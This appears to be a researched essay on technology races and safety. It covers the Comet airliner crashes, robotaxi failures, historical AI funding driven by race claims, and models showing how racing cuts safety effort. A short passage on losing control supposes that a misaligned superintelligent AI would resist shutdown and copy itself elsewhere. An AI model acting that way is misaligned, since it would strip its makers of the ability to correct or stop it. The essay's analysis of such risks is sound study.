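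The Comet's weakness was metal fatigue, in which a load too small to break a part the first time will crack it after many repetitions. An airliner's cabin expands slightly each time the plane climbs into thin air and contracts when it descends. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the cabin was about 50 per cent greater than usual.

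The rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure before breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested sections of it to twice. The company and the regulator both believed that a cabin which survived double pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company's engineers calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners of the windows, less than half of what the metal could bear. But that was an average over two or three inches of skin, and the stress at the very edge was probably above 40,000.

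Some of the danger was knowable before the first passenger flight. Between 1949 and 1951 aircraft designers came to realise that fatigue could break wings, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wing for it. The inquiry found that until about mid-1952 nobody had realised that cabins needed similar tests. In October 1952, five months after passenger service began, a draft requirement for military transports called for tests that pressurised the cabin 10,000 times.

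De Havilland ran such a test in the summer of 1953. The cabin section withstood about 18,000 pressurisations, including 2,000 from earlier tests, before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample. But it had earlier pumped the same section up to double pressure, which no Comet in passenger service had undergone. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that this overload had permanently changed the metal at the window corners through a process called cold-working, making it more resistant to fatigue.

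On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC took its Comets out of service while de Havilland made changes "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", but the changes didn't address metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March with the cause still unknown, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples after about 900 flights, killing 21.

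Government scientists then put a whole Comet fuselage into a tank, filled it with water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside. Water barely compresses, so the cabin would tear rather than explode when it failed. This aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after about 1,830 more simulated ones, the skin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Wreckage later recovered near Elba showed fatigue at the corner of another squarish window.

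The inquiry did not blame de Havilland for the design, which it judged good engineering practice for its day. The FAA notes that the company was competing to be first with a pressurised jet service, but that doesn't show that haste caused the mistake. A year's delay would have helped only if someone had thought to test a fresh cabin, as British rules required from 1956. The decision to resume flights in March 1954 is harder to defend, because nobody knew why the first aircraft had broken up.

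De Havilland suffered the crashes, and its rivals then learned from them through a public report. Boeing designed the 707 so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load. But the crashes can't fully explain Boeing's success. It had started on its own jet prototype in 1952, before any of the crashes, and the 707 could carry roughly twice as many passengers as the redesigned Comet 4. BOAC used the Comet 4 to open the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, about three weeks ahead of Pan Am's 707s, but coming first again did de Havilland little good.

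### Self-driving cars

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and by 2016 much of the car industry was trying to catch up. In August 2016, Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. A month later, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. General Motors, which had bought the start-up Cruise, planned a driverless taxi service for 2019. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

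None of this happened on time. Tesla opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, also missed its goals. In March 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years of production, enough for a million trips a day, but in the spring of 2025 its fleet was about 1,500. These statements were partly forecasts and partly promises, because the companies wanted to attract investors and engineers and win over regulators.

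Uber, another latecomer, had the first fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it discarded its record of her earlier movement. Uber had not designed it to handle pedestrians outside a crossing. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back its response for a second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms made the car brake needlessly. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while its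 own software was driving.

The operator in the driver's seat, who was the last safeguard, was watching a video on a phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had no safety division, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff didn't tell regulators plainly about the dragging. Lawyers hired by the company later found that staff had meant to rely on a video to show it, but in some meetings a poor internet connection kept officials from seeing the whole video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits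 three weeks after the crash, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling about 250,000 rides a week across several cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 57 million miles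 are too few for a useful comparison of deaths. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Argo AI's closure suggests that reliability alone did not decide the outcome. Ford and Volkswagen shut it down in 2022 although it had had no scandal like Uber's or Cruise's. Ford had decided that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. General Motors likewise gave the time and money needed to expand as its reason for closing Cruise. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could pay for more than a decade of losses, and Waymo raised another $5.6 billion in 2024, mostly from Alphabet.

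Money and reliability are hard to separate, because reliability took years of expensive testing. A company without the money could not achieve it, and one that cut corners could lose its permits or backers first. Money was not enough by itself, since Cruise had billions of dollars and still failed.

Unlike de Havilland, Waymo also stayed ahead after taking an early lead. But its head start didn't keep competitors out of the market. By late 2025 the Chinese company Baidu was reporting about as many driverless rides a week as Waymo had reported that spring. The head start helped mainly by giving Waymo more time to test, while Uber and Cruise were trying to catch up.

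### Why advanced AI might be different

None of those leads let the leader stop others from following, but the argument for racing to superintelligence is that this one would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower others while nuclear deterrence still held, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat deterrence itself, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that works. The paper describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention, so one breakthrough would lead to others. The nine atomic bombs the United States owned did not help it invent its next weapon in this way.

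Katzke and Futerman give three conditions for coming first to be decisive. The jump in military power must be sudden, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one. It must also overcome nuclear deterrence, and rivals must fail to stop the project while it is under way.

A four-month lead could be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how fast AI improves once it does most of the work of improving itself. If a rival follows the same path *t* months behind, and capability on some agreed scale doubles every *d* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. For a four-month lead, that factor is about 1.3 if capability doubles every year, 16 if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 if it doubles every week. When growth slows, the rival draws level again, so the lead is permanent only if the leader uses it in time to stop the rival.

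The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the leader could make its dominance last only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. The United States tried none of these against the Soviet Union when it had an atomic monopoly, though the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. With so few bombs, it might not have succeeded. But anyone who counts lasting dominance among the benefits of winning should say whether the winner would take such steps, and should account for the harm they would cause.

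### How fast a lead would disappear

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, much as the bombing of Hiroshima had proved that an atomic bomb could work. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Rivals can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could also steal the models themselves.

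The atomic case partly answers this argument. Soviet spies learned a lot about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still took four years to catch up, mainly because it lacked uranium and factories. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades through manufacturing skill and huge investment. In AI, methods spread quickly but advanced chips do not. If a country's strength comes to depend on how many copies of a capable system it can run, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a rival with the same software and a tenth of the chips would still be far behind. The leak argument, though strong against a lead based on ideas, is therefore weaker against one based on hardware. But the advantage from chips goes to whoever has the most of them, who may not be whoever built a new model first.

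A related objection is that AI development, unlike the Moon race, has no finishing line. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the countries that gain most will be those that use AI widely, which may not be the ones with the best model. On this view, being first to demonstrate a model matters less than having AI that hospitals, factories and armies can depend on.

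Supporters of racing can answer that AI able to improve itself would effectively be a finishing line, since whoever built it first would pull away. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns usually diminish, and because chips, factories and electricity would limit growth even if ideas came quickly. Greater intelligence also might not overcome a nuclear deterrent. Many of China's nuclear systems aren't on any network, and the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attempt to disarm a rival. These reasons for doubt aren't conclusive, because nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does nearly all AI research. But a self-improving system would have to both improve quickly and defeat deterrence to give its owner the decisive advantage that supporters of racing expect.

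### Winning and losing control

Coming first would also be worth little if the winner couldn't control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which in theory is also when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even a system that stayed under control might give the few people directing it enough power to end democratic government at home.

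Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race, argues that a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the dangerous moment to make its systems safe without being overtaken. This is a good reason to want a lead if the lead is real and the leader is willing to use it this way. Rendall and colleagues question whether an American government that has shown little concern for safety would slow down, and whether China would wait quietly while it did. The size of the lead also matters. If rivals can catch up in four months, as DeepSeek did with o1, the leader has at most four months to spend on safety, and it may already have cut safety margins to get ahead.

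BOAC could ground its Comets within hours and keep them there while scientists looked for the fault. A superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal would have a reason to stop its makers from switching it off, and might copy itself elsewhere before they tried. Its makers would therefore need to make it dependable before first deploying it. De Havilland tested the Comet more than the rules required and still didn't produce a dependable aircraft until its second attempt.

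## How race claims raised and directed money

People who want money for a new technology can say that they will soon build it, or that a rival will. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, calls the first claim a promise and the second a threat. Garvey argues that American AI researchers raised money with promises in the 1960s, lost much of their funding when they broke them, and won it back in the 1980s with the threat that Japan would build AI first.

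Garvey considers a threat just as good as a promise for raising money. A threat is better in one respect, because funders aren't let down when it fails to come true, as they are when researchers fail to build a thinking machine they promised. If researchers warn that Japan will build one and Japan doesn't, the funders are relieved, and may even believe that their own spending averted the threat.

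### The promises of 1957

On 14 November 1957, six weeks after Sputnik, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, a fellow AI pioneer, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

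Simon and Newell's boldest claim was that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that this one had no date. Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon and Newell admitted they had few successful programs as evidence. Their own program found proofs in logic. Others could tell a letter O from an A, play a fair game of checkers or design small electric motors.

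The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in a *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. He advised forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without defining the words. Simon and Newell responded in their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* to his charges that they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They said they had used the words exactly as people use them of human beings. They answered the charge of irresponsibility by saying they believed they had a duty to alert society's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away.

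None of the four predictions clearly came true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The date for the theorem prediction depends on which theorems count as important. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. By a stricter standard, the date might be May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The music prediction has no agreed date, because it depends on which critics one asks. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, large numbers of psychologists began to think of the mind as a kind of computer only in the late 1970s, once they had personal computers in their laboratories. Even then, most of their theories were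 not programs.

In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. A chess programmer whose recollections appear in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered him arguing that such predictions spurred the field towards important goals. That is a good reason to set a target, but Simon had presented the four statements as forecasts.

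Garvey credits the predictions with persuading ARPA, the Pentagon research agency founded after Sputnik, to fund AI at unprecedented levels. The connection was probably less direct. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that ARPA's computing office dates only from 1962, and that its first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, was most interested in computers as partners for people. He had reasons to fund AI apart from the predictions.

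By the early 1970s the researchers had delivered far less than they had promised ARPA, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He recalled that their first proposals had been much too optimistic, but they felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. In his account, officials eventually decided to teach some of them a lesson, and cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

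The cuts had other causes besides broken promises. During the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for basic research without a military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept to the policy. From 1975, George Heilmeier, the director of DARPA (formerly ARPA), made AI researchers name practical uses and milestones. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s to 42 per cent in 1980. DARPA's total budget, adjusted for inflation, also shrank between 1970 and 1976, so AI researchers would have struggled for funding that decade even if they had delivered what they promised.

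Cutting off funding for people who missed their goals also had a downside. DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 because progress was too slow. Within three years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT concluded that speech sounds were much easier to analyse than anyone had thought.

### The threat from Japan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. It wanted to spend ten years developing computers that would run logic programs on many processors in parallel. A programmer would give such a machine facts and rules, and the machine would work out what followed from them. The ministry hoped this would lead to machines that could translate languages and handle Japanese text more easily. The project was mainly basic research, with no plans for commercial products.

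Garvey gives the Fifth Generation Computer Project's budget as $500 million. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project employed around 100 young engineers and received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. That is about $42 million a year.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and former student of Simon's, raised alarm about the project in the United States. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, such as doctors or chemists. The Japanese planners had consulted him, and he gave a speech in Tokyo praising the project and calling for more international collaboration. Back home, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would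 become the main source of wealth, that Japan meant to dominate the knowledge industry, and that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large national project in response.

Feigenbaum also had a financial interest in expert systems. He had co-founded one start-up, Teknowledge, and sat on the board of another, later called IntelliCorp, in which he held a large block of stock. Both later won government contracts under the programme that his book helped win support for. He may still have been sincere, since people often invest in what they believe in.

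Other computer scientists doubted the threat at the time. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, had visited the project and found about 40 engineers, all under 35 and borrowed from computer companies for three years. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1983), he recalls asking who was working on common sense, which was his own field and one of the project's goals, and being told that no one was. He expected the parallel machines to work but thought the more ambitious goals needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. For the same reason, he opposed an American programme modelled on Apollo. Apollo had succeeded by cutting everything outside its plan, but in AI nobody could say in advance which research would matter. He preferred to fund researchers' own proposals and worried that under a single government plan, the group with the best political skills would win.

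Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, attacked the book on different grounds. He wrote in 1983 that leading American AI researchers, by which he meant Simon and Newell, had said a quarter of a century earlier that the ambitions the book attributed to the Japanese were nearly achieved.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, used the threat of Japanese competition to win funding, but they didn't believe in it. They had visited Japan and come back thinking the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Kahn wanted a big American programme anyway because he thought chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, and he admitted doing so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The argument worked so well that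 a senior congressional aide complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and advised Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

The fear had some basis. Japanese companies were taking the market for memory chips from American ones, and people reasonably asked whether they could do the same in AI. But success in chips was weak evidence of what a small research project on logic programming would achieve.

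Several other programmes started at about the same time:

| Programme | Who paid | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Japan | $417 million |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | United States | $1 billion |
| ESPRIT, first five years | European Community | $1.5 billion |
| Alvey, 1984–1990 | Britain | $500 million |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), from 1983 | American companies | nearly $70 million a year by 1985 |

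Excluding MCC, the Western programmes came to about $3 billion, seven times what Japan spent. This comparison slightly overstates how much the race with Japan raised spending, because ESPRIT and Alvey supported information technology in general and Europe had its own worries about falling behind. Feigenbaum's book can't have caused all of the programmes. American companies set up MCC in January 1983, the year the book appeared, mainly in response to Japan's success in microelectronics.

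### Where the Strategic Computing money went

Strategic Computing cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to DARPA's own accounts. Almost all of this was new money on top of the existing budget for computer research, so no other project had to lose funding. Most computer scientists accepted the money whatever they thought of the plan.

Kahn saw the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would allow better parallel computers, those computers would run AI software, and that software would run military applications. He wanted to build up the lower layers and see what became possible. Cooper thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for results they could picture, so he insisted on naming three applications in advance: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

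All three applications depended on expert systems. The best existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. Strategic Computing promised systems with 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second. Hardware engineers were making rapid progress on speed, but the number of rules was a harder problem because people had to get them from experts one at a time. Writing the 475 rules of MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, had taken twenty person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years for each system.

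DARPA hoped to avoid this problem with a generic expert system, a ready-made framework for building systems on any subject much more quickly. In 1984 it chose Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to develop one, giving them initial contracts of about $1.8 million and $1.3 million. Teknowledge had not yet finished a product. Its framework arrived late and never did all that the company had promised. IntelliCorp's researchers each solved their own part of the problem, but their solutions didn't fit together.

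Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who took over the computing office in 1987, decided not to renew the contracts. He had already argued that expert systems worked because of clever programming for particular tasks, not because anyone had found general principles of intelligence. If he was right, there were no such principles on which to build a generic system. The essay *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, adds that the fast computers arrived, but expert systems could not make good use of them.

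The need to impress funders directed work on the driverless vehicle. The defence contractor Martin Marietta built it near Denver, and DARPA planned a series of public demonstrations, each faster and harder than the last. In May 1985 the vehicle drove itself along about a kilometre of road in under 18 minutes, slower than walking pace. Six months later it had to reach ten kilometres an hour. DARPA invited journalists and then added another demonstration each year, partly because a visible success would help keep Congress interested in the whole programme.

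Detecting the road with cameras proved far harder than expected. Shadows caused errors, as did dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac and, in autumn, low sun reflecting off pebbles in the surface. Software that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and its replacement failed on curves. Because the next demonstration was always a few months away, Martin's engineers concentrated on whatever it required. One program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its developers couldn't test it in a car park. Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration.

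Martin's vehicle was also supposed to let university researchers test their ideas, but it was too busy, and the researchers worried that they were becoming subcontractors for a show. Martin needed the vehicle to go fast, while some of the vision research was better done at low speed. Carnegie Mellon's team built its own vehicle, NavLab, and was still using it years after DARPA had cancelled Martin's. A planned demonstration can impose useful discipline, as it did for Apollo, but Apollo's engineers mostly knew what they had to build.

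### What the money bought

Some parts of Strategic Computing did very well, including its work on parallel computers. At the start, many engineers doubted that a computer with thousands of processors could be practical. DARPA supported two successful designs, the Connection Machine from the start-up Thinking Machines and Intel's Touchstone series, which set speed records within two months of each other in 1991. Programmers found the machines difficult to use, and Thinking Machines later stopped making computers, but *ARPA and SCI* traces many of today's parallel designs to research from this period.

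Another success was MOSIS, a service that combined many researchers' chip designs into a single production run. A university group could email a design and have a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS peaked in 1989, when it handled 1,880 projects. Speech recognition, which DARPA had abandoned in 1976, exceeded the targets of the 1983 plan.

DART, a planning program, cut the time needed to organise a large military move from days or weeks to hours. The army used it in 1990 to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that within months DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. He had an obvious reason to say so, but even a much smaller saving would have been a good return on a modest program. DART was itself an expert system, built for a single task.

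Scholars disagree on whether these results justified the cost. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed at machine intelligence but probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme, and better than most. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, is harsher, arguing that the programme still failed despite its useful by-products, which look small beside the billion dollars and the original goals.

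Both judgements leave out what the same researchers would have done with ordinary funding. The best results owed little to the supposed race with Japan. Kahn had funded MOSIS before Strategic Computing began. Speech recognition was recovering because of discoveries made in the late 1970s. DART was one of a few small, realistic projects that a new manager added near the end. The failed work was closer to what Cooper had used to sell the programme, including the driverless vehicle and the expert systems meant to run it.

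The emphasis on grand AI goals also led DARPA to overlook cheaper options. In a 1984 report for the Pentagon, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks recommended building on small, powerful microcomputers, which commercial competition was already improving. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations were replacing the specialised computers that AI researchers had asked DARPA to buy. Computer networking, the field that produced the internet, stayed almost entirely outside the programme until its last years, because the official in charge of networking had enough money and wanted to avoid the political attention.

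Still, Kahn might not have got the money for parallel computing without the Japanese threat, even though he thought it was exaggerated. His office's whole budget in 1982 was $82 million, and Congress was not otherwise eager to pay for computer architecture. The fair criticism is that Congress agreed to pay for one thing, got another, and never asked for an account. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing to Congress after 1988 and moved the work into a new programme for high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman suggest that Congress should require a review at the end of any project on this scale. That would at least make it a little riskier to use threats to win funding.

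American computer scientists later called the Fifth Generation project a failure, but Garvey notes that few of them judged the Western programmes by the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference had declared that programme a success from the beginning because "We've got the money."

### China and the AI companies

In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. There is little public evidence of a Chinese crash programme, but American companies have also used the claim for purposes other than raising money.

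Race claims have been most common in arguments against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make the United States fall behind Chinese companies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though it is unclear how much the warnings about China contributed. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited competition with China to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data.

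Military suppliers used the claim of an AI race with China to sell their products. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

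Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each policy suits the business of the company that supports it, although Anthropic's position also follows from its stated fears about AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. Because the race can be used to support both policies, a legislator can't choose between them on that basis alone.

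In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The fund promised to oppose policies that would help China lead in AI. This shows that companies expect the race argument to work. It is much weaker evidence that the argument has changed what politicians do, since many already wanted lighter rules or a tougher line on China.

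### Who is paying for the data centres

Companies are spending far more on AI than the programmes of the 1980s cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Some of this spending is not for AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

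Customer demand explains a large part of this spending. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. If the buildings and equipment last five years on average, the spending of 2025 and 2026 would have to bring in roughly $230 billion a year to recover its cost, before electricity, wages and profit. Only part of the two labs' revenue reaches the companies that own the data centres, but those companies also have many other customers and use AI in their own search, advertising and office products. Present demand therefore justifies a lot of building, but probably not all of it.

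The rest is a bet on future customers, and here a race does matter, though mainly one between American companies. Each fears that if it waits until demand is certain, another company will already have the chips, the electricity and the customers. Even if China gave up on AI, Microsoft would still be afraid of losing customers to Google. The companies are taking real risks to avoid falling behind. The companies, including Oracle, have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, some of it on leases of up to 30 years. The building has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. These figures come from *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026).

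Competition with China directly accounts for very little of the money. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for 2024 was about 0.25 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Even if the request had since grown tenfold, it would be less than 3 per cent. Some investors put money into AI because they believe in a race with China. Soon after publishing his case for racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, which is also small beside the companies' spending.

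The China argument probably has more effect on the conditions for building data centres. The Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, written in the language of global dominance, called for removing regulations, speeding up construction and discouraging state laws on AI. These measures can make a data centre cheaper or get it finished sooner, but nobody has a good estimate of how much extra building they cause. In 2017 Altman asked for billions of dollars of public money to keep up with China. Private investors and customers have since supplied far more than that, and the companies now mainly want the government to let them spend it on construction.

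## Why hurry reduces safety effort

A race can bring in more money for a technology and still leave less safety work done. Crowding out is the safety and reliability work that a project would do if arriving early brought no advantage, but leaves undone because speed has priority. It can happen in four ways:

- Managers move money, staff or computing power from safety work to whatever brings the finish closer. "Reactor safety research and the push for the breeder" gives measured cases.
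- They shorten or skip tests, as the Osprey programme did.
- They overrule the safety staff, who may keep their jobs and budgets but can no longer stop anything.
- People hold back bad news, because reporting a fault would cost the project time.

A race also makes rivals less willing to cooperate on safety research, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so each has to find out for itself what another may already know.

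Companies can spend too little on safety even without a rival. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. A company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own loss would pay only about $10 billion to avoid a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself in the same disaster. A company may also omit a test simply because nobody thought of it, as with metal fatigue in the Comet airliner's cabin.

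To show that a race crowds out safety work, researchers need to know what a project would have done without the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the closure of safety teams at major AI labs as evidence that the labs are cutting safety to go faster. That may be right, but a company can also close a team to save money or end an internal dispute. Nobody can observe the same lab with and without rivals, so researchers have built mathematical models in which they can remove the rivals.

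### A contest in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability equal to its own safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.

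A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

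Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. One happens to have a capability of 1.4 and the other 1.0. Each team's choices depend on what it knows.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent, but a tenth of its wins would end in disaster. Its chance of winning without disaster would be 0.55 × 0.9, or slightly less than 50 per cent, so the cut isn't worthwhile.

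If each team knows only its own capability, each does best by choosing a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.7 and wins, with a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one knows it can win only by taking more risk. With no precautions, it would score 1.0. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of 0.4, which is the gap between their capabilities. Any more safety would let the weaker team overtake it. The chance of disaster is now 60 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

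The table gives the chance of disaster for this pair of teams, then the average over all possible capabilities.

| What the teams know | This pair | Average, two teams | Average, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 30% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 60% | 42% | 67% |

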